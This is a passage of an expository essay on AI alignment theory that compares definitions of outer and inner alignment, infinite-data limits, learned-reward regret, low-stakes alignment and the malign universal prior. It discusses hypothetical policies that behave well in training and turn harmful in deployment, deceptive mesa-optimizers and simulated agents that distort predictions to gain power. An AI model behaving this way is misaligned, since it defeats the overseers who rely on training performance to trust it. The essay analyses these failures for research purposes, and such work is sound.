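Wentworth did not always apply his definition to the same thing. In the post, he said that the training environment and objective are what fail to be aligned with those of deployment. In the comments, he also included the architecture. Hubinger understood him to mean the whole training process, which would be outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimization, is aligned. The same training setup can count as outer aligned under one of these readings and not under another.

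Take the objective and the training data alone, and allow every possible policy. Let π be an optimal policy and let *x* be a situation that never occurs in training. Define a second policy π′ that copies π everywhere except in *x*, where it does something terrible. Both policies earn the same expected reward in training:

$$E_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi'\Big] = E_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

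So π′ is optimal too, and if *x* can occur in deployment, the setup is not outer aligned. Better rewards don't help, and neither does more training data unless it covers every situation in which the system could do harm. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave an example in which developers attach a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. The digit changes nothing that matters, but a policy that behaves well only when it sees a 0 is now optimal in training, so the setup is not outer aligned.

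Adding the architecture makes the definition easier to satisfy, because it limits which policies exist. If the network never receives the extra digit, no policy can respond to it. If the maze agent sees only in greyscale, it can't learn to pursue red as such, although it might still learn to pursue a particular shade of grey. Developers can also express a preference among policies by charging for complexity. Let *C*(π) be the complexity of a policy and λ a positive weight, and let training maximize

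$$E_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big] - \lambda\, C(\pi).$$

This tends to rule out π′, which needs extra machinery to recognize *x* and misbehave there, but it may also favour the red-chaser over the door-seeker. Whether the setup passes then depends on which of those two policies is simpler in that architecture. Hubinger kept such facts about inductive bias out of his definition.

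If we assume perfect optimization, it makes no difference which optimizer developers use or where it starts, because a perfect optimizer always returns a top-scoring policy and the definition already covers every such policy. This simplifies the definition but ignores gradient descent's inductive biases, which help in practice. If a large network *can* represent π′, the setup fails even if gradient descent would never produce π′. Accounting for these biases would require judging the models that training actually returns, and then "the process is outer aligned" would mean little more than "the process produces good models".

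Hubinger had resisted the broader usage for much the same reason. A commenter had asked him about a model that hacks its own recorded loss, and had suggested speaking of the outer alignment of the whole training process, including hardware and software. Hubinger accepted that the hack was an outer alignment failure, but he would call an entire training process just "aligned", not "outer aligned". He used "outer" and "inner" for different components of the task of aligning that process. The outer components were the objective, loss function and environment, and the inner ones were the inductive biases, architecture and optimization procedure. Including the environment fits a little awkwardly with his later insistence that his definition looked only at the objective, but he may have meant the environment that generates rewards, not the sample of it that a model meets in training.

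*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* draws the boundary differently, treating outer alignment as a property of a "reward provision process", meaning whatever determines the reward the AI gets. The process is outer aligned if the actual AI would produce good enough outcomes by maximizing that reward to the best of its abilities. A security hole in the reward hardware would matter only if this particular AI could exploit it. This definition is much easier to satisfy than one that covers every possible policy, but a process that is outer aligned for one model may not be for a more capable successor.

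### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that nearly every failure is an outer alignment failure under Wentworth's definition. Training never matches deployment exactly, and nobody can simulate every dangerous behaviour in advance. So whenever an agent does something bad in a situation that training did not cover, it counts as an outer failure. Ngo added that nearly all plausible threat scenarios involve an AI gaining access to capabilities it lacked in training, and he could not see how such a failure would ever count as an inner one.

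Ngo thought the definition would also count dangers that *did* appear in training as outer alignment failures. He reasoned that if the optimizer had not removed them, they must have been too small a share of the training data, which is again a fault in the distribution. This part of the objection goes too far. If a dangerous behaviour ever lowers reward in training, and some available policy avoids it without losing reward elsewhere, then the dangerous policy is not optimal, and Wentworth can classify its survival as imperfect optimization. Ngo is right only where the architecture forces a trade-off, so that the best available policy does worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones.

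Wentworth replied that outer alignment requires an architecture that is robust to the distribution shifts that matter, not identical environments, and he pointed to causal structure learning as a field that aims at this. Its methods try to learn which variables influence which others, so that a model's predictions still hold when some other part of the system changes. The reply shows that the definition is possible to meet, but it is less reassuring about the maze, where the doors were red every time. To work out that reward follows the doors and not the colour, a learner needs either some mazes in which doors and the colour red don't appear together or an assumption built in beforehand.

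Ngo instead proposed what he called the conventional view. Bad behaviour is an outer alignment problem if the training reward function, or a natural generalization of it, would have rewarded that behaviour highly. It is an inner alignment problem if a mesa-optimizer chose it deliberately to further its own goals. If neither holds, it is a robustness problem, not an alignment problem. Wentworth tried to apply his argument to these definitions as well. He said that if the reward function gives the bad behaviour a high reward, outer alignment has failed, and if it doesn't, the training process has failed to optimize.

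The second half does not follow. In a building with blue doors, the red-chasing agent gets no reward, but it may have been optimal in training, where the doors were red. In that case, training fully optimized the reward, and the agent failed because the doors changed. The argument needs the extra premise that good performance carries over from training to deployment.

Later in the same exchange, Wentworth accepted a division that supplies this premise. Outer alignment, in the narrower sense, means that the reward function gives good policies high reward when they are evaluated on the deployment distribution. Robustness means that policies which perform well in training also perform well in deployment. Together with full optimization, these two conditions yield an aligned system, whether or not it contains an inner optimizer. In an update to his post, he wrote that the narrower definitions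 divide the subject reasonably, though he found the names misleading. He still held that inner optimizers are a problem in their own right only insofar as they exploit imperfections in the outer optimizer.

Ngo also complained about usage. He quoted Christiano, Hubinger and Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger. All three had described inner misalignment as something that can show up in deployment after good performance in training, and none required the model to have hacked the training process. Wentworth answered that he wasn't arguing about definitions. He said his argument used only a definition of outer alignment and would work just as well with "silly beans" in place of "inner alignment". That is true of the deduction, but his title and examples reclassify what other people called inner alignment failures.

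He also believed that his definition of outer alignment came from Hubinger, who had once given a formula for the optimal policy much like the one above. He had read the expectation in that formula as covering only the training data, but Hubinger replied that he had meant it to cover all data. What it means to average over "all data" then became a separate dispute.

Common usage has stayed closer to Ngo's position. On AXRP (2025), the host Daniel Filan said that people often use "outer misalignment" for bad behaviour that training rewarded, and "inner misalignment" for bad behaviour that comes from inductive biases, for example when a model has a bad goal from the start but behaves cooperatively and is never rewarded for misbehaving. Wentworth would call that model an outer alignment failure, provided its training score was optimal.

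Adam Shimi, another commenter, objected to the word "all". He thought it practically impossible to find an objective for which every optimal policy generalizes well, and suggested requiring only that some aligned model be optimal. If the data then push training towards a misaligned optimal model, he would call that an inner alignment failure. Under this definition, the reward for reaching doors still counts as outer aligned, but so does a reward that is the same for everything. Shimi also pointed out that the easiest fix for what he called an inner failure would sometimes be to change the objective, which makes "inner" an odd label for it.

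### Scoring whole policies

*Reframing inner alignment* (2022), by davidad (David Dalrymple), gives a later version of the two-part scheme and sets the margin that Wentworth had left open. He credited the breakdown to Wentworth, although he had found nothing online to link to. He replaced outer alignment with *reward specification*, which means finding a function *J* that scores whole policies and whose optimal or nearly optimal policies are desirable. The other part, *adequate policy learning*, means finding a policy that is nearly optimal for *J*.

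Let π̂ be the policy that training returns. For some margin ε and some probability *p*, the scheme requires that

$$\big|J(\pi) - \max_{\pi'} J(\pi')\big| < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ is safe}, \quad \text{and} \quad P\Big(\big|J(\hat\pi) - \max_{\pi'} J(\pi')\big| < \varepsilon\Big) > p.$$

It follows that π̂ is safe with probability greater than *p*, because every policy within ε of the top score is safe. The main improvement is that both conditions use the same ε. For example, if *J* scores the three policies in the earlier table, an ε of 0.005 is small enough to exclude the disastrous policy B, but the developers then have to show that training gets within 0.005 of the top score.

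An ordinary reward function scores what a system does in the episodes it goes through, but *J* takes a complete description of the policy as input. When another commenter, Erik Jenner, asked whether this included behaviour outside the training distribution, davidad confirmed that *J* evaluates a policy on all trajectories. In his view, *J* therefore needs no special detector for deceptive policies, because a bad policy must do something bad on some trajectory, and *J* can mark it down for that.

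Davidad credits Wentworth, but davidad's scheme classifies the red-chasing agent as a failure of policy learning, whereas Wentworth's original definition made it an outer alignment failure. The agent has a low *J* because *J* takes the blue doors into account. Its perfect record in training means only that a finite sample of mazes gave a poor estimate of *J*. Davidad is closer here to Hubinger, who also judges performance on every input, and distribution shift becomes part of the problem of finding the policy. Davidad thought the best hope of solving it was provable guarantees, such as bounds on how far a policy can fall short of the best one.

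Such guarantees require *J* to be an exact mathematical function, so it has to include a formal model of the world. Jenner considered a sufficiently robust model hopelessly intractable. He worried that an AI might notice a difference between the model and reality, and so have a policy that *J* rates highly but that destroys the world once deployed. Davidad agreed that this would be a vulnerability, but guessed that it was limited by something like the total variation distance between the model and the world, so that a distance of 1 per cent could add at most about a 1 per cent chance of failure. This is correct for any single policy, because total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But the distance depends on the policy. A model might be accurate to within 1 per cent for a policy that stays in familiar situations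 and badly wrong for one that seeks out situations where the model fails.

Turner raised a related worry that some policies very probably do harm while exploiting *J* to get a good score. Davidad conceded this for most choices of *J* and said that any such policy would be an outer alignment problem.

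## What the infinite-data limit assumes

Hubinger included "perfect training and infinite data" in his definition so that whether an objective is outer aligned would not depend on how models generalize. In the maze, an agent that does as well as possible at every blue door it will ever meet cannot be the agent that seeks red, regardless of the architecture or optimizer.

For supervised learning, where a model gives answers and a loss scores them, the condition is easy to write down. Let *X* be the set of inputs that the model meets in training and deployment, and let ℓ(*y*, *x*) be the loss for giving answer *y* to input *x*. The model *M* is optimal in Hubinger's sense if

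$$\ell(M(x), x) = \min_y \ell(y, x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

If each input has a single best answer, any two optimal models agree on all of *X*, and inductive bias can only choose between models that behave identically on every input they are used on. If some input has several best answers and one of them is harmful, the loss has failed to penalize the harm. In both cases, only the objective is being judged. The difficulties come from the phrase "every *x*".

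### Two meanings of infinite data

In statistics, infinite data usually means an unlimited number of independent samples from one distribution *D*. As the number of samples *n* grows, a model's average loss approaches its expected loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(M(x_i), x_i) \;\to\; E_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(M(x), x)\big].$$

The infinite-data limit removes errors due to chance, such as a good score on a lucky sample, but it adds no information about inputs that *D* never produces. If every door under *D* is red, a billion mazes contain no more information about blue doors than ten do. If one maze in a thousand has a blue door, an unlimited sample contains unlimited blue doors, and the red-seeker succeeds in only 99.9 per cent of mazes. A perfect optimizer would therefore reject the red-seeker, though a real one might not.

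*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for finding such cases. The method trains several models that perform about equally well on the original distribution but behave differently outside it. The more such models it can produce, the less the data determine a single solution. Without further assumptions, a good score on held-out data from the same source therefore doesn't reliably show which model will do best elsewhere.

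Shimi and Wentworth used different meanings of infinite data in the comments on *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. Shimi had explained that infinite data makes it unnecessary to consider generalization or inductive bias. Wentworth replied that this was "just wrong", because the error comes from a difference between the process that produced the data and the deployment environment, which no amount of data removes. Shimi agreed, but said that he and Hubinger meant that the training data already contain every input the system will see in deployment. He added that this is obviously impossible in practice.

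### The same scan in two hospitals

Wentworth then objected that even a data set that includes everything can have different proportions of training and deployment data. Training data could make up 25 per cent or 98 per cent of it, and the optimal model can differ between the two cases.

His example was a model that predicts cancer from MRI scans. A scan has so many pixels that the same image will probably never occur twice in a real data set, so a model can be right about every case it has seen. With infinite data, images would repeat with different labels, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer.

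Suppose one particular image turns up equally often in two hospitals. In the training hospital, 70 per cent of the patients with this image have cancer, and in the deployment hospital 30 per cent do. If a share *w* of the pooled data comes from the training hospital, the cancer rate among all copies of the image is

$$0.7w + 0.3(1 - w) = 0.3 + 0.4w.$$

If the model must choose one label and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best label is "cancer" when this rate is above one half, which happens when *w* is above 0.5.

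| Share from training (*w*) | Pooled cancer rate | Best single label | Wrong on pooled data | Wrong in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | no cancer | 40% | 30% |
| 0.98 | 69.2% | cancer | 30.8% | 70% |

Both pools contain all the data from both hospitals. The model that is optimal at *w* = 0.98 makes fewer mistakes on its own pool, yet it mislabels 70 per cent of the deployment patients with this image. Wentworth added an extreme case in which both sources supply infinite data but the share from deployment shrinks to zero. For instance, there might be *n*² training scans and *n* deployment scans, with *n* growing without bound. The best label in the limit is then the one that is best for the training hospital alone.

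A different loss function sometimes helps. If the loss penalizes a missed cancer four times as heavily as a false alarm, "cancer" is the best label whenever the rate is above 20 per cent. The pooled rate is never below 30 per cent, so the weighting of the hospitals doesn't affect the best label. Asking for a probability instead of a label doesn't help, because the best answer is the pooled rate, which changes with the weighting. Telling the model which hospital the scan came from does help, because it can answer 70 per cent for one and 30 per cent for the other at any weighting that includes both.

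Hubinger replied that in supervised learning the weighting is irrelevant, because perfect loss requires the right answer on every data point, however rare. This is correct if each input has one right answer and some model in the class gives all of them. It doesn't hold in the scan example, where two patients have the same image but different diagnoses, so no model can be right about both. Read literally, the definition then has no optimal models to apply to, and the loss function satisfies it vacuously, as a reward with no maximum does.

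Wentworth objected that assuming a fixed right answer for each input removes everything that makes generalization a problem in practice. Hubinger replied that he intended this, because he wanted a definition of outer alignment free of generalization issues. Wentworth thought a definition should still work when those issues arise, by separating them out. Wentworth seems to be right about pooled data. At *w* = 0.98 the optimal model does badly in deployment because the two hospitals differ, but under the definition this counts as a fault in the loss function.

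He also argued that the problem can arise even when no two images are identical. Real learners can't represent every function, and they treat many different images alike. Any group of images that a model treats alike behaves like the single repeated scan, even if each image has a definite diagnosis.

Chest X-rays offer a rough real-world parallel. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) compared one system's performance at four centres. Between 4.3 and 32.9 per cent of patients had pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), depending on the centre. Of the images the system flagged for effusion, between 14 and 89 per cent actually showed it. These comparisons are exploratory because some centres had few positive cases, and the study did not establish what caused the differences.

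### Optimality in deployment

For reinforcement learning, Hubinger gave an answer that avoids the weighting problem. He accepted that frequencies matter there. An agent that can't see round a corner, for example, should turn towards the side where the exit usually is. He therefore asked for the optimal policy in the *Markov decision process* that the model will actually meet. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical description of a task. It consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward. The relevant policies are those that achieve

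$$\max_\pi \; E_{\text{deploy}}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

Only the subscript differs from Wentworth's formula, which averages over training.

We can use the same rule for the scans, and Wentworth suggested a definition of this kind, with models "evaluated on the deployment distribution". This is equivalent to setting *w* to zero. The best label is then "no cancer", and what happened in the other hospital is no longer attributed to the loss function.

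The drawback of this version of the definition is that the training data, infinite or not, no longer affect the verdict. The limit simply assumes that the optimizer has already solved the deployment problem. The verdict also depends on the environment, so this version doesn't quite judge objectives in isolation, which is what Hubinger had set out to do. A reward for reaching red things works well in a building where the exits are the only red things, but badly in one that also contains a red sofa.

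Ngo asked what "the actual MDP" could mean when the world keeps changing. Hubinger didn't think change was a problem in itself, because we can treat it as part of a more abstract state. If the exit moves every Monday, for example, adding the day of the week to the state gives fixed rules again. This version also treats the deployment world as a settled fact, which matters for predictive models. *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* argues that almost nothing would be outer aligned if optimal models had to reason from the universal prior, which gives more weight to simpler possible worlds.

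### Inputs that never arrive

Ngo raised a different problem about the phrase "every input it ever encounters". Any model encounters only finitely many inputs, so it could be optimal by memorizing the answers. Suppose a medical model only ever receives 1,000 questions. A lookup table with the best answer to each would have the lowest possible loss, whatever it contained for other questions.

Another commenter turned this into a dilemma. Intuitively, a table of memorized answers isn't intent aligned, because it isn't trying to do anything. But a memorizer is always among the optimal models, so if memorizers are never intent aligned, no objective is outer aligned. Hubinger could instead count the table as aligned because it never does anything bad. That is defensible as a description of those 1,000 answers, but a developer who doesn't know the questions in advance would want assurance about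 question 1,001, and it gives none. Limiting the model's size would exclude large tables, but then whether an objective is outer aligned would again depend on the architecture.

Ngo assumed that Hubinger meant all the inputs that the model *could* encounter. Hubinger rejected this reading because it was stronger than he needed and harder to define, since it relies on a counterfactual. The inputs a model could have encountered depend on which changes to the world we allow. For example, a patient with a very rare disease might have come to the clinic, or a hostile user might have typed a sentence that made the model fail. If we allow any string of characters, the inputs include a million pages of gibberish, and there may be no fact about how a careful expert would have answered.

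But if only actual inputs count, the verdict can depend on luck. A model might give instructions for making a poison whenever someone types a certain phrase. If nobody ever types it, the model is optimal and has done nothing wrong. The inputs also depend on the model, so one that bores its users into asking only easy questions could have optimal loss on everything it receives.

This reading also weakens Hubinger's case for imitative amplification, because a model is guaranteed to equal HCH only if it predicts perfectly on all possible inputs, not just the actual ones. Suppose someone asks the deployed model whether the town needs a new bridge. Its loss is zero if its answer matches what a human would say after asking it about traffic and costs. But nobody asks the deployed model those further questions, so they aren't among its actual inputs. It could give absurd answers if asked about traffic,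 match exactly what a human misled by them would say about the bridge, and still be optimal. To guarantee HCH, Hubinger has to include among the inputs at least the counterfactual questions that the imaginary human would ask.

### Rewards on unfamiliar ground

Hubinger also acknowledged that, when we treat the world as an MDP, the original reward function may not be well defined over all of it. He thought that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept when it isn't. In a simulated maze, the program has a list of doors, and the reward checks whether the agent has reached one. A real building has no such list, so someone has to decide whether an open archway or a door leaning against a wall counts. Two rules can give the same rewards in every simulated maze but different rewards for reaching the archway, so the reward used in training doesn't determine which rule we are supposed to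 evaluate.

Sometimes the reward does have a value in unfamiliar places, but only by accident. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. When the robot meets lava, the classifier's output is meaningless, and so is the reward computed from it. The robot may drive straight into the lava. The paper simulates this in a small grid world with lava on the test map but not on the training map. An agent that took at face value a reward designed without lava in mind went through the lava.

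In the comments on Wentworth's post, Hubinger suggested that outer alignment means the reward encourages good behaviour in the limit of infinite data, while inner alignment means the trained model behaves well according to the reward. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a sharper version of the example there to show why this limit has to cover more than training. Suppose the reward gives +100 for walking on lava, but the training maps contain no lava. If we apply the condition for outer alignment only to those maps, the reward meets it because the +100 never affects anything. After deployment, the robot walks into lava and collects its 100 points. This is good behaviour according to the reward, so the robot also counts as inner aligned, and under these definitions it has burned up without any alignment failure.

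Shah concluded that the definition must quantify over all possible distributions. He disliked this because anyone who claims that an objective is outer aligned would have to argue about every situation that could come up. He preferred to ask only whether the reward encourages good behaviour in training, and to require separately that the learned policy behave well in deployment. The lava reward passes the first test, but the policy fails the second, so the accident still counts. Outer alignment also becomes a property of behaviour that is easier to check.

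Hubinger's deployment version depends only on the world the robot actually enters, not on all possible distributions. The reward fails if that world has lava the robot can reach, because the optimal policy goes there, and passes if it has none. But Alice didn't know about the lava. Someone who wants to certify a reward before deployment still faces Shah's difficulty, because they lack evidence about which world the robot will enter and have to consider every plausible one.

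Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should not take the written reward literally at all. Their method treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the map she had in mind. Let *w\** be the weights of the true reward and *w̃* those that the designer wrote down. For a training world *M̃*, the method assumes

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\, E\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}\big]\Big),$$

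where φ(ξ) lists the features of the robot's path, such as how much grass it crosses, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. In words, designers tend to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in the training world. On a map without lava, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so the written reward doesn't favour either. A cautious planner then goes round the lava, and the simulated robot did. The written reward can still fail Hubinger's test, because a policy that maximizes it literally may go straight through. His definition assesses an objective on the assumption that a model optimizes it as written, and the danger in a bad objective partly depends on that assumption.

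### Low error and high regret

Developers often learn a reward function from human judgments instead of writing one, and then check its accuracy on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) studies how much this check can establish by comparing the reward model's expected error on its data distribution with the *regret* of the policy trained on it. Regret is how much less true reward that policy earns than the best policy. The paper proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. However, for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a reward model to reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when developers penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy, a common precaution in training language models.

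A case with two actions shows how both results can hold. Action G has a true reward of 0.9, and action B has one of 0. The reward model scores G correctly but gives B a score of 1. If B makes up one in a thousand of the examples, the average error is 0.001. But the policy that maximizes the learned reward chooses B every time, so its regret is 0.9.

To rank B above G, the reward model has to be wrong by at least 0.9 in total across the two actions. The average error is smallest when the whole mistake is on B, which makes it 0.0009. An average error below 0.0009 therefore rules out this ranking for these data. But if B makes up only one in ten thousand examples, the same mistake gives an average error of 0.00009, so no single threshold is safe for all data distributions.

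Two recent papers describe the same dependence with a *coverage* term, which measures how well the data represent the behaviour that matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret by the reward error and a coverage factor. This factor becomes large, possibly without limit, when the trained model often produces outputs that are rare in the data. In the example, the policy chooses B a thousand times as often as it appears in the data.

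*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a bound in the other direction. Whatever learning method developers use, some true reward forces a regret of the order of

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C \log|\mathcal{F}|}{N}},$$

with a probability that stays away from zero. Here *C* is larger when coverage is worse, ε is the error that remains because no available reward model matches the true reward, $R_{\max}$ sets the scale of the rewards, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of reward models to choose from, and *N* is the number of samples. As *N* goes to infinity the second term disappears and the first stays exactly as it was. So infinite data in the statistician's sense can leave a learned objective badly wrong. These are worst-case results, and they don't show how often real reward models fail this way. They do show that a low error on the available data isn't enough to establish outer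 alignment in Hubinger's sense, because the optimal policy may do mostly what the data mostly leave out.

### When the two definitions agree

Hubinger's and Wentworth's definitions give the same verdict when training already matches deployment. If every policy has the same expected reward in both, then

$$\arg\max_\pi E_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big] = \arg\max_\pi E_{\text{deploy}}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

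The same policies are optimal in both settings, so the two definitions agree if they use the same standard of good behaviour and the same class of models. In the hospital example, if both cancer rates are 30 per cent, the pooled rate is 30 per cent for every *w*. Unlimited samples in the ordinary sense are then enough, without imagining that the model is trained on its own future.

The definitions only need the same models to be optimal in training and deployment, which is a weaker condition than an exact match between the two distributions. If each input has one right answer and some available model gets them all right, training only has to include every deployment input with some positive frequency. One blue door in a thousand mazes would be enough, given a perfect optimizer. But the match has to hold for every policy under consideration. Recordings of careful drivers may accurately represent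 what a careful driver encounters, but they contain little about what happens to a car that runs red lights.

The inputs in deployment always differ somewhat from those in training, if only in their date, so Paul Christiano looked for a setting in which this difference does little harm. In *low stakes alignment*, he assumed that any small number of decisions matters little and that developers keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces in deployment. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but it adapts before the damage adds up. He argued that a good objective is then roughly all that developers need.

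His argument compares the system's outputs with those of an aligned model that is about as capable. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output *y* at step *t* and behaves in an aligned way ever after. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one. Because $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The total loss compared with perfectly aligned behaviour therefore splits into one term per decision:

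$$U_0(y_0^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

Retraining is meant to keep this sum within the order of ρ*k*√*T*, where ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause and *k* is the delay before the system learns from new data. Take ρ = 1 and *k* = 10, and ignore the constant factor. After 10,000 decisions the bound is 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a million it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The average loss from adapting keeps falling even though the system never sees its inputs in advance.

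Christiano acknowledged that the proof works only for convex losses, which have no misleading local optima, and that the losses of neural networks aren't convex. He still expected a similar result to hold for neural networks and thought the experiments he knew of were consistent with that. The assumption about ρ is harder to accept. It requires that no AI system can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training before the next update. If a model can cause a catastrophe on a single new input, as Hubinger feared, ρ is enormous and the bound is useless.

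## Predictors as a test of the infinite-data limit

In his *Overview*, Hubinger judged two proposals based on prediction to be probably not outer aligned, even though a model trained only to predict looks like an easy case for the objective-level definition. If such a model is optimal on every input it meets, its predictions are as accurate as they can be, and accurate predictions seem harmless. For one of the proposals, Hubinger relied on an argument about an idealized predictor that favours simple computer programs. Other researchers replied that this argument describes what happens with too little data and so doesn't count against an objective under a definition that assumes unlimited data.

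### The universal prior

A *prior* gives weights to hypotheses before any data arrive. In the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that print strings of symbols, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. As Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the probability of a string *x* is the total weight of the programs that print it:

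$$P(x) = \sum_{T \text{ prints } x} 2^{-K(T)},$$

where *K*(*T*) is the length of program *T* in bits. A predictor that has seen 0101 compares *P*(01010) with *P*(01011). Suppose only two programs still fit the data. One is 100 bits long and prints 0 next, and the other is 103 bits long and prints 1. The first has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If a 1 arrives, the first program drops out and the second makes all later predictions. No computer can carry out this calculation in full. The lengths also depend on the programming language, so there are many universal priors.

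Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that such a prior could be *malign*, meaning that agents with their own aims would influence its predictions. In Xu's version of the argument, someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates the person and the room around them. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and finds the person in it. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants run a simulation of ours. The prior weighs programs only by length, however long they take to run, and the starting conditions of a universe may take fewer bits to write down than those of a room. Xu compares the third program to a trick in a made-up language in which programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in that language is to put Python code in quotation marks and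 run it, which bypasses any safety features of the made-up language.

If the third program is short enough, its inhabitants control part of the prediction. They could infer that their universe is simple and that people elsewhere may consult the universal prior, and they could work out which parts of their own world would be simplest to read as output. They would then have a reason to reproduce the true data for a long time, because a program loses its weight when it makes a mistake. When someone uses the prior for an important decision, such as which program to run next, the inhabitants could output a false prediction that serves their aims.

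Xu guessed that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a simple universe containing such agents and a way of reading its output. He estimated that the data identifying an important decision made with the prior come to at least a million bytes. Any program that fits that much data is long, so specifying the extra universe adds little to its length.

Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then turns need not be longer than an honest one, because the agents inside it decide to turn and no extra instruction is needed. The claim that these agents could find their output is weaker, since they can't observe which parts of their world anyone is reading, if anyone is, and a wrong guess achieves nothing. People who have studied the argument still disagree about it. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) recalls his earlier view that the universal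 prior is a sound way to reason. On that view, if the prior gives real weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, perhaps people should too, and then it isn't under attack. He has since changed his mind "somewhat".

### Microscope AI and STEM AI

Hubinger applied the argument to *microscope AI*, a proposal in which developers train a model to predict some data, use transparency tools to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. He reasoned that perfect prediction might involve deceptive optimization, so microscope AI is probably not outer aligned if outer alignment refers to behaviour at minimal loss. He added that the argument depends on an uncomputable limit and that practical approximations could be completely fine. That reassurance is weaker if the argument depends little on Solomonoff's prior and can be put more generally, as *"The Solomonoff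 Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* claims.

Hubinger gave a similar verdict on *STEM AI*, a model trained only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, but for a different reason. He expected the best such models to have convergent instrumental goals, which are aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any task and could bring a model into conflict with people.

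In *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that these verdicts are hard to reconcile with Hubinger's opinion of imitative amplification. To imitate a person, a model predicts what the person will do and then does it. If optimal prediction is malign, optimal imitation must be malign too, yet Hubinger thought imitative amplification was probably outer aligned.

Finnveden's main reply was that a predictor using a universal prior isn't optimal in Hubinger's sense. Different universal priors give different predictions, so some do better than others on the data that arrive. Agents who distort a prediction to gain power make it less accurate, so the prior that does best on all the data can't contain agents who succeed in this. Finnveden wrote that a model that answers every STEM question correctly has no "wiggle room" to work against people, since any change to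 an answer would make it wrong.

Misleading agents can still do well on the training and validation data and give false predictions only in deployment, so developers can't tell such a model from an optimal one beforehand. Finnveden therefore counted the malign prior as an inner alignment problem, like the mesa-optimizers that gradient descent might find. In both cases, inductive bias favours a power-seeker that fits a finite set of data but behaves differently when circumstances change. His classification seems right under Hubinger's definition, which requires optimal loss on the deployment inputs too.

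The "wiggle room" argument works only if each question has a single best answer. A theorem may have many correct proofs, and a model could choose among them to influence the reader without ever being wrong. The model loses this freedom if the loss compares its probabilities with those of a fixed source of text, because only the source's own distribution is optimal. But that distribution can still be harmful, since a perfect prediction of what an expert poisoner would write next may contain working instructions. The argument also covers only a model's outputs, while microscope AI involves looking inside the model. For microscope AI, Finnveden suggested either judging the whole system, including the people in it, or accepting that the definition may not be useful.

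A commenter objected that the reply assumes the real world isn't a simulation, since a perfect predictor inside a simulation would predict any interference by the simulators. Finnveden answered that he would want accurate predictions of whatever world he was in, and that such simulators could control events anyway. He added that unlimited data from deployment would include any interference, so a model could learn whether it occurred.

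### The argument from the limit

Shah reached the same conclusion in a comment under Finnveden's post. Solomonoff induction is a learning process, but the definition is about the loss at the optimum. If "at the optimum" means the limit of infinite data, Solomonoff induction is not malign in the usual sense, whichever programming language defines the prior. The worry is that malign agents take over after finite data and make the limit irrelevant.

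A standard bound shows how the limit can be safe and the worry still justified. Suppose a program of *K* bits prints the true data. The predictor gives this program a weight of 2⁻ᴷ at the start, so it can't give the true data as a whole a lower probability than that. Taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_t -\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \le K.$$

The total loss stays below *K* however long the sequence is, so the average loss per symbol goes to zero. Whenever the predictor gives half or more of its probability to the wrong symbol, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most *K* times. But the bound doesn't limit when these errors happen. If *K* is a million, it allows a million of them, and malign agents would save them for the decisions that matter most. If one of these errors is fatal, the data that would have corrected the predictor never arrive.

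### Demski's objection

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, commented that Finnveden's conclusion was reasonable but possibly misleading, because "prediction" alone does not define an objective. The objective needs both a loss function and a distribution over which to average the loss. Suppose two hypotheses fit everything seen so far, but one says that the next symbol is 0 and the other says that it is 1. If the prior gives the first hypothesis three quarters of the weight, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is 75 per cent for 0. If the prior gives it one quarter, the best forecast is 25 per cent, even though the loss function and the data are the same.

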